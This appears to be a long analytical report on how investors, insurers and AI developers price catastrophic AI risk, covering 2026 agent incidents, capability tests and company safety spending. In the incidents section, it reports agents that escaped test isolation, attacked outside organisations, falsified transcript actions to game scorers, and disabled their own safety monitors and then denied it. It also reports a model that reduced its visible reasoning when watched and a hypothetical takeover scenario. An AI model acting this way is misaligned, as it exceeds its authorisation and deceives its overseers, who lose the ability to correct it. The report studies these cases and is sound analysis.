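The economist Robin Hanson extended the formula to 200 years in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* and found a 1.6 in 100,000 chance that a shock would destroy more than half of capital. He asked how extinction could be likely if investors saw almost no chance of anything close to it. When he instead used an α of 6.27, which comes from historical falls in consumption, the chance of such a shock was 85%.

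That 85% is too high because it combines a rate of 0.734 shocks a year, which includes small shocks, with the 6.27, which describes only contractions of 10% or more. Contractions that large happened in about 3.8% of years. Using that rate lowers the chance to about 17%, which is still roughly ten thousand times Hanson's first estimate.

The share returns cannot show which estimate is right, because the period contained no catastrophe by Pindyck and Wang's definition. The estimated odds of a huge shock depend on a curve fitted to small shocks. Hanson acknowledges that very large disasters may follow a different pattern, and that markets would not price extinction at all.

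A more basic problem with using the estimate as reassurance is that Pindyck and Wang assume investors know the true probabilities, so their method cannot reveal whether investors underestimate them. They draw the opposite conclusion to Hanson and want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes. In their model, people would permanently give up almost 7% of their consumption to rule out losses above 15%.

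### Paying too much for protection

Investors may also overpay for protection against disasters. Put options on US share indices have historically cost more than they paid out.

Some of that gap is a normal risk premium. In Pindyck and Wang's model, insurance against shocks of any size costs 1.3 times the expected loss, while insurance against only shocks that destroy 40% or more costs 5.6 times the expected loss.

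Luck could explain more of it. Suppose a put costs $1 a year and pays an average of 50 cents a year in normal times, plus another $30 in a great crash that comes once in sixty years. Its average payout is $1 a year, but in any period without a great crash, buyers seem to have paid twice what it was worth. Investors overpaid only if the gap is too large for both explanations together to account for.

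Newspaper coverage provides some evidence that investors take the risk of war into account. In *War Discourse and Disaster Premia*, Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong analysed 7 million *New York Times* articles from 160 years and found that shares earned higher returns after periods with more talk of war. Investors had either demanded extra compensation for a real risk or pushed prices down too far. But talk of war explained only 1.35% of the variation in returns when the researchers tested it on new data.

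The year-2000 computer fault is a case of heavy spending on a disaster that never came. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and little went wrong when the date changed.

Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less on Y2K repairs also had few failures. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The dispute remains open because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs. The incentives to prepare were also unusually good, because everyone knew the deadline and each organisation could test its own systems and would suffer much of the damage if they failed. AI developers have no such deadline, and much of the damage from a catastrophe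 would fall on other people.

### What separates foreseen disasters from missed ones

| Danger | Earlier example | Protection for sale | Would buyers be able to collect? | Prices beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | None for a century | Gold, US shares | Yes | Mostly calm until the last week |
| Second World War | First World War | Gold, US shares | Yes | Fell years ahead |
| Nuclear war, 1962 | None | Very little | Perhaps not | Shares fell about 4% |
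| 2008 crisis | 1930s | Options and default insurance | Mostly | Too little extra return for severe slumps |
| Covid-19 | SARS and older pandemics | Options, but little insurance | Yes | Record high in February |
| Frontier AI catastrophe | None | Very little | Only if it is recoverable | No clear sign of fear |

The contrast between the two world wars suggests that a recent example helps investors foresee a disaster. Ferguson thinks investors stop reacting to the memory of a world war after about 25 years. But an example can also mislead, and SARS may have made investors too relaxed about Covid.

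People can act on their fears about a risk if they can trade protection against it. The Chicago Fed (2018) describes how insurers can pass hurricane and earthquake risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. According to *Insuring the ‘Uninsurable’* (2022), insurers sold no such protection against pandemics because losses would strike the whole world at once. But the 2008 crisis shows that investors can misjudge a risk even when they can trade it.

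The risk of extinction from frontier AI resembles the nuclear case, because nobody would be left to collect a payout. A severe but recoverable cyberattack run by AI is closer to Covid, because survivors could collect a payout but little insurance is available. Smaller AI accidents might give investors an example to learn from, as they had in the 1930s. They might also get people used to alarms that end without a disaster, as the Balkan crises did before 1914.

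These cases can't show how often investors miss disasters. Investors arguably missed three of the four disasters in the table that happened, but even with a random sample of four, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. This sample wasn't random, and famous surprises are easier to remember than dangers that investors feared but that never arrived. Chadefaux adds that predicting a war may help prevent it, so unpredicted wars may be overrepresented among those that happen.

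If investors missed most disasters, calm prices would give little reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade is 5%, and that prices stay calm in 75% of cases where one is coming and 95% of cases where none is. Seeing calm prices should then lower the estimate only to about 4%.

A fairer historical test would take every disaster that experts had publicly warned about, whether or not it happened, and work out how much people would have made or lost overall by buying protection after each warning. Large profits would suggest that investors underprice unfamiliar disasters, while losses much larger than a normal risk premium would be evidence against underpricing.

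## Incidents and capability tests

AI has not caused a catastrophe, but in 2026 it caused smaller accidents that might teach insurers, investors and regulators what to expect. Agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into other organisations' computers without permission. The known damage was small, though some developers took months to notice the intrusions. Tests show that AI has become much better at attacking computer networks since 2024. It is less clear whether AI helps amateurs make biological weapons, because the main laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

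### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the worker processes that serve its datasets and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

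OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

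OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the hacking test, but they decided not to halt it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software server. They shut it down and made repairs, then resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response.

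Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the breach to its models on 20 July while investigating a different alert, and told the public the next day.

### Slow discovery elsewhere

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 hacking tests and found that its models had attacked real organisations through an internet connection that should not have existed. A model stole credentials and a database from one organisation. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, according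 to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

Anthropic first reported three breaches because the AI it used to search its records missed a fourth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Four breaches in about 141,000 tests is roughly one in 35,000, so a company running a million such tests a year could expect nearly 30. The rate would be much higher among tests that had internet access by mistake, since a properly isolated model has no outside system to attack.

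Google and Meta also blamed faulty test set-ups. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, partly because a fictional target shared its web address with a real company (*The Tireless Threat*). Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says the outside testing firm Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access.

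The Australian case happened outside a hacking test. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but did not email the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. The agency overlooked the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days.

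| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Late July | Late July |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | Agency emailed 10 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July |
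| OpenAI, New South Wales government | Around the start of October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |

More incidents probably remain to be found. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, though some cases involved little more than spam. Fortune (2026) describes agents leaving messages for each other on a German wiki, which OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found its breaches because it started looking, and that nobody knows how common such hacking is. A rise in reported incidents since July therefore partly reflects more searching.

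None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident is still the worst it has found. The victims' costs are mostly unknown. One of the few public figures is for OpenAI's own review of old records, which Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts at more than $500,000 a day. Six months at that rate would cost about $90 million, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion that the MIT study counted as a catastrophe.

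### Simulated network attacks

Controlled tests measure ability better than incidents do, because every model gets the same task. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, with the same limited amount of computing, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

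Models get further with more computing. In April 2026 the institute reported results with ten times that limit, under which Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. By May a later version had completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, but the progress since 2024 is too large to be chance. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Earlier models had averaged fewer than two of that attack's seven steps.

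These networks were easier targets than many real ones because no staff were trying to stop the attack and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence about a defended network, since OpenAI's agents got deep into a working company's systems before its staff shut them out. However, hundreds of agents took part, so the incident does not show what a single agent could do against the same defences.

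### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the main laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners with biology. In summer 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

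The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. A standard 95% interval includes effects ranging from a cut of more than three-quarters in the success rate to a near tripling. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

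The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory training, who might need help with only one difficult step. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so an insurer or regulator relying on this one today is using evidence about models that are more than a year out of date. AI progress in hacking is a poor guide to what a newer trial would find, because an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself but can only advise a person doing laboratory work.

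### Four years without a catastrophe

About four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared, with no AI catastrophe. If the yearly chance had been p throughout, the chance of getting through all four years would have been (1 − p)⁴. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record excludes only yearly probabilities above about 53%.

The record is still some evidence that the risk is low. A person who began evenly split between a yearly chance of 10% and one of 0.1% should now give the higher figure a weight of about 40%. Even this small shift assumes that the danger stayed the same, but the models of 2023 could not have carried out the July attack, so the first of the four years is weak evidence about the coming year.

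### Learning from near misses

Near misses offer more to learn from because there are more of them. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

near misses per year × chance that each becomes a catastrophe

Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are five serious near misses a year and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 0.5%. If more capable models doubled the number of near misses and tripled the chance that each became a catastrophe, the yearly chance would rise to about 3%. If repairs instead halved both, it would fall to roughly 0.1%.

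Companies can count near misses if they look for them, but estimating the other factor requires judging what stopped each one. In July, Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion and cut off access. The agents also had the narrow aim of scoring well on a test. Many of them stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, which makes the outcome less reassuring than if a known safeguard had stopped the attack.

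Safeguards also protect less when they fail together. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the same mistake disables both. Several developers shared a weak point of this kind in the test environment that Irregular used. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a website while Irregular was testing it, and that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other companies in the same environment.

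How much an incident should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was under one view than another. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that developers cannot reliably control their agents. They also think an incident like the July attack had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if that view is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The attack should then raise their estimate from 10% to 25%. Someone who thought the attack equally likely either way should not change their estimate.

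### Forecasts made beforehand

Few people seem to have estimated the probability of such an incident beforehand. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, predicted in January that within a year coding agents would cause a security failure comparable to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. He argued that people were growing careless about how much access they gave agents because nothing had gone badly wrong yet. He was right about the timing and largely right about the carelessness, but he was thinking mainly of people running agents on their own computers, and the damage was much smaller than his comparison suggests. He also predicted that engineers would solve the problem of isolating AI-written code within the year, but that looks too optimistic after July.

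*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, described a leading company finding in January 2027 that its newest model might be able to escape, survive and copy itself. OpenAI's agents escaped about six months before that date, but they were not trying to survive or spread. The incident also doesn't settle the question that forecasters debating AI risk in 2023 thought most useful, because no one has shown that an agent could acquire resources and then withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

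These forecasts are weak evidence that the danger has grown faster than people expected, because predictions that came close are easy to find afterwards and no one has counted the ones that failed. It is also informative that people who follow AI closely were surprised, though they described their surprise only after the event. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she began the investigation expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and was wrong about the scale, the cooperation and the motive. If a specialist was that far off, insurers and regulators probably were too, but few of them have published an estimate to compare with what happened.

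### A warning or a contained failure

Cotra thinks the attack was a warning of something much worse. She fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and draw in newer models. If the company handed more and more of its work to AI, the hidden agents could eventually control the company. She writes that the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. The figure describes how far the behaviour has developed, not the probability of a takeover.

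Part of Cotra's concern is that agents tampered with the records that people would use to catch them. About 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained falsified actions. The cases they found were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot. Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation by about the end of February 2027.

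Others see a failure of ordinary security that the companies are now fixing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported in July. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The outside researchers did not check this claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

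OpenAI took twelve weeks to give a warning in the Medicare case, but its response has since become faster. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm when they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

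Prevention has improved less clearly. In *What Also Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, calls OpenAI's earlier conduct highly negligent and its later conduct much better, but notes that its most advanced model escaped another test environment on 20 September. In early October, two agents working on internal coding jobs switched off or removed safety monitoring, and one then denied it (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases matter despite their small scale because faster detection depends on the monitors staying on.

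Knowing what caused the behaviour would help decide between the two views. If it came mostly from impossible tasks and badly isolated test systems, better engineering should make it rare. If training more generally rewards agents for getting round obstacles, similar behaviour may return in new forms as agents become more capable. METR, where two of the three outside researchers work, wants independent investigators to examine the causes and whether a developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The July review did not cover the causes or the planned fixes.

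So far, the incidents justify a higher estimate of the chance of expensive accidental cyberattacks, which agents have shown they can carry out. The incidents are weaker evidence about extinction, which would require agents to pursue a harmful goal for much longer and against people determined to stop them.

Catastrophic risk would appear underpriced if serious breaches kept happening after developers had declared the causes fixed, while insurers and regulators still relied on tests of much older models. Underpricing would seem less likely if independent investigators with full access to the records found that serious breaches per million agent runs were falling sharply, even as the agents became more capable.

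## Company spending on safety

AI developers know more than insurers or investors about how their systems fail, so the computing and time they give up for safety are some evidence of how seriously they take the danger. Only Anthropic appears to have published the share of its research computing that goes to safety, which was about 6% in one week of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work after accidents, but only for weeks at a time. Both released new models days after their chief executives backed slower progress. Competition could explain this conduct even if both companies judge the risk correctly.

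### Six per cent of research computing

The 6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. It is safety work's share of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Safety work includes alignment (making a model's goals match what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and safety testing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic calls the figure conservative, because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

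The share was about 12% for research that AI agents carried out, so it must have been below 6% for the rest. This may be because Anthropic finds safety tasks easier to hand over to agents. The sample week ended the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the figure cannot show whether Anthropic changed its priorities after the summer's incidents.

Figures from Anthropic's prospectus allow a rough conversion into dollars. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) of Texas A&M University reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of the year. If the other 73% was all research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or $1 billion a year. The true figure could be well above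 or below that, because some of the 73% went to free users and to Anthropic's own use of its models, and the estimate excludes safety researchers' salaries. For comparison, Jones thought the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year.

Anthropic's draft prospectus, which circulated in September, did not give investors a safety budget. Hindustan Times reports that the draft called safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear, and described it as competing with computing and expensive staff for limited funds. The budget may be missing partly because Anthropic does not keep separate accounts for safety. According to Gan, the public version says the company plans its computing as a single pool, and the 6% figure relied on best-effort labels.

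OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable figures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. The promise did not cover computing secured later. If OpenAI's stock of computing had doubled every year, the whole promised amount would have equalled 2.5% of the stock three years later. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the work in May 2024.

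Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although it is a share of computing rather than of the whole research budget.

### Why comparisons with capital spending mislead

Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. That sum covers several years and will buy computers that safety researchers also use, so comparing it with the $1 billion for safety computing, which is about 0.2% as much, is misleading. If the shares above stayed constant, about $23 billion of the $518 billion would pay for safety computing.

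How much a company spends on safety also depends on what it counts as safety spending. Anthropic says it checks every action its research agents take before they carry it out. In August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. A company could count all this as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running agents. News reports also differ on what the 6% includes. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as "safety monitoring", which is much narrower than Infobae's list.

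Some safety work also helps to sell products. Customers want an agent that follows instructions and does not delete their files, so a developer would pay for that work even if it thought a catastrophe impossible. Its safety budget would then overstate its concern about catastrophe. A low share of computing used for safety can understate that concern, because safety research usually needs less computing than training the largest models.

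The most serious gap is that nobody knows how much safety work would be useful. Spending 6% on effective methods protects a company better than spending 30% on ineffective ones.

### A model of how much computing to move

Gan tries to calculate what more safety computing would achieve. In the model, a developer divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. Over 18 months its AI advances from automating computer programming to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The monthly danger of losing control is

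λ = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use for a month, k is the danger from each step up in ability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. H is the sum of the monthly danger over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the starting share, safety research produces enough knowledge to halve the danger from any given model about every eight months. Tripling the share shortens this to about six months. The improvement is modest because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the other half has diminishing returns.

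If the developer keeps its computing shares unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising the safety share to 14.8% throughout, by taking computing from customers, lowers the chance to 58%. For the same loss of service to customers, the developer can lower it to 51% by giving safety more than a third of its computing at first and gradually reducing that share. Starting high works better because knowledge gained early protects against later risks, and customers lose less while models are weaker and computing is scarcer. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases H falls by about half.

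The developer could take the computing from capability research instead. Halving that research's share of computing would delay the finish by only about four months, because the developer's stock of computing keeps growing. Safety researchers would gain time, but customers would wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, the computing for safety should come from capability research once that research uses more than about 64% of the total. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company should slow its capability research, though its true research share could be below 64% once the computing for free users and internal use is excluded.

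These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% is an illustrative judgement by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the 75% to 40%. The model shows how to divide computing if safety research works that well, but provides no evidence that it does. The model also assumes that there is a single developer with no profit motive, and that the danger ends once the AI outperforms top experts. If the danger continues past that point, following one of Gan's rules still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output.

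### Pauses and withheld models

Pausing work sets a company back immediately, so it is better evidence of how seriously it takes safety than a budget is. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its own account, *Path to Astra*, says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the company wanted to tighten its security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. She calls this an expensive decision of a kind that AI companies almost never make.

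OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet. Hindustan Times reports that the company decided not to resume training that model. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users accurately about the work it had done.

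By 17 November, about seven weeks after news that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1, the research group Epoch AI had tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch AI's own office work (*Our latest work*, 2026). Data that OpenAI published in late November also include a stronger model that it has not released. The September pause was therefore probably short, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether the newer model has the faults that held back GPT-6.1.

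Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, a day before it identified its models' first known attacks on real organisations, according to The Signal. It also paused its riskier training environments (simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) for several weeks, as it described in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The length of task that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, losing two weeks of progress would leave a company with agents whose longest tasks were about 8% shorter than they would otherwise be. Losing seven weeks would make them about 25% shorter. That is a real sacrifice in a close race, though no pause so far seems to have stopped all of a company's progress.

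These pauses also followed accidents or worrying test results, and a company that cared only about lawsuits, customers and its reputation might have paused too. The pauses show that developers respond to failures they can see, but are weaker evidence of how much weight developers give to a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Weaker promises and quick releases

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own rules in 2025,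 saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Anthropic's chief executive has since argued that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

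OpenAI's release of Astra in September is harder to reconcile with caution. Outside testers found that about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, the model wrote down much less of that reasoning. Rodriguez reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The company did limit access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

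Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. OpenAI also released a model on 22 September, after Altman had backed Amodei's call. By mid-November Anthropic had a newer model, Fable 5.2. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

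The September model conflicts less with Amodei's essay than the timing suggests. Amodei had asked for slower improvement, not a halt to training or releases, and a company would have done most of the work on a September model before the essay appeared. Anthropic also says it has delayed releases and restricted access to models while it improved safeguards. The revenue it gave up is not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the risk.

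### The race argument

Rodriguez points out that a company that holds back a model can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. It therefore bears the full cost of a delay, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. It will delay by itself only if

s × Δ × D > c

where D is the damage from a disaster, Δ is how much the delay lowers the chance of one, s is the share of the damage that falls on the company, and c is the profit it loses.

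Suppose there are five similar developers, and a delay by one of them would lower the chance of a $3 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would save society $3 billion in expected damage. It would cost the company $6 billion in profit, but $5 billion of that would go to its rivals, so society would lose only $1 billion and the delay would benefit it overall. Suppose also that any such disaster would cost each developer $500 billion, whoever caused it, because investors would abandon the whole industry.

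| | Profit each delaying company loses | Its own expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays alone | $6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All five delay together | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |

Each of the five companies refuses to delay alone but gains from a joint delay. Each would gain even more if the other four delayed and it carried on, so an agreement would need a way to detect violations. Chief executives could estimate the risk correctly, sincerely ask for a slowdown and keep building at full speed. Their companies would still underprice the risk, but the cause would be an externality rather than a forecast error.

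The argument is weaker if rivals cannot take the customers. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand for computing has historically exceeded supply, so a competitor with no spare computers might gain little from a short delay. Gan concludes from the shortage that Anthropic could sell more service than it does, and so must value its research computing above the revenue it could earn from customers. Some of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals.

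Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company attracts the best staff and other companies copy its practices. If he is right, Anthropic might lower the total risk by staying at the frontier, and its refusal to stop would not show that it gives the risk little weight. Mowshowitz doubts this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

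### Calls for a slower pace

In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that senior executives signed the letter and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,324 within days, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

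The large number of signatures from people whose pay depends on AI is evidence that concern is common inside the companies. But the signers gave up little by signing, and they asked governments to develop tools for a slowdown without asking their employers to begin one.

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He argued that an extra year or two of research now, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

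Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the evaluators had started work by November. Their access could help catch companies that break the agreed standards or limits, but it does not itself slow progress. In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves itself.

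Fist, Khan and colleagues take the danger seriously but do not support a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are unsure whether its benefits outweigh the harm that badly designed rules could do. If automated research became dangerous enough, they would encourage companies to move resources towards safety work and wider use of existing AI.

Sceptics think the companies are acting out of self-interest. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing before the share sale, though he believes its worries are sincere. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up, which would mean the two companies lose less from a slowdown. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies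 were writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the centre.

A company that fears a disaster could also profit from proposals to prevent one. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, and a limit on the pace of progress would slow the leading companies but might also protect their lead.

Actions that help competitors are more convincing. In November OpenAI published internal figures on how well its models predict text, a rough measure of progress in the first stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that this showed rivals more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the disclosure but warns that the measure leaves out later training and is hard to compare between companies.

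### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training in 2023, asks outside experts to grade AI companies on their published policies and their answers to a survey. Its July 2025 *AI Safety Index* used 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI received a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. This method favors companies that publish more, and a panel working from documents cannot easily tell whether a company follows its own rules.

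In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. Anthropic's evidence was therefore too weak to settle whether the model was dangerous.

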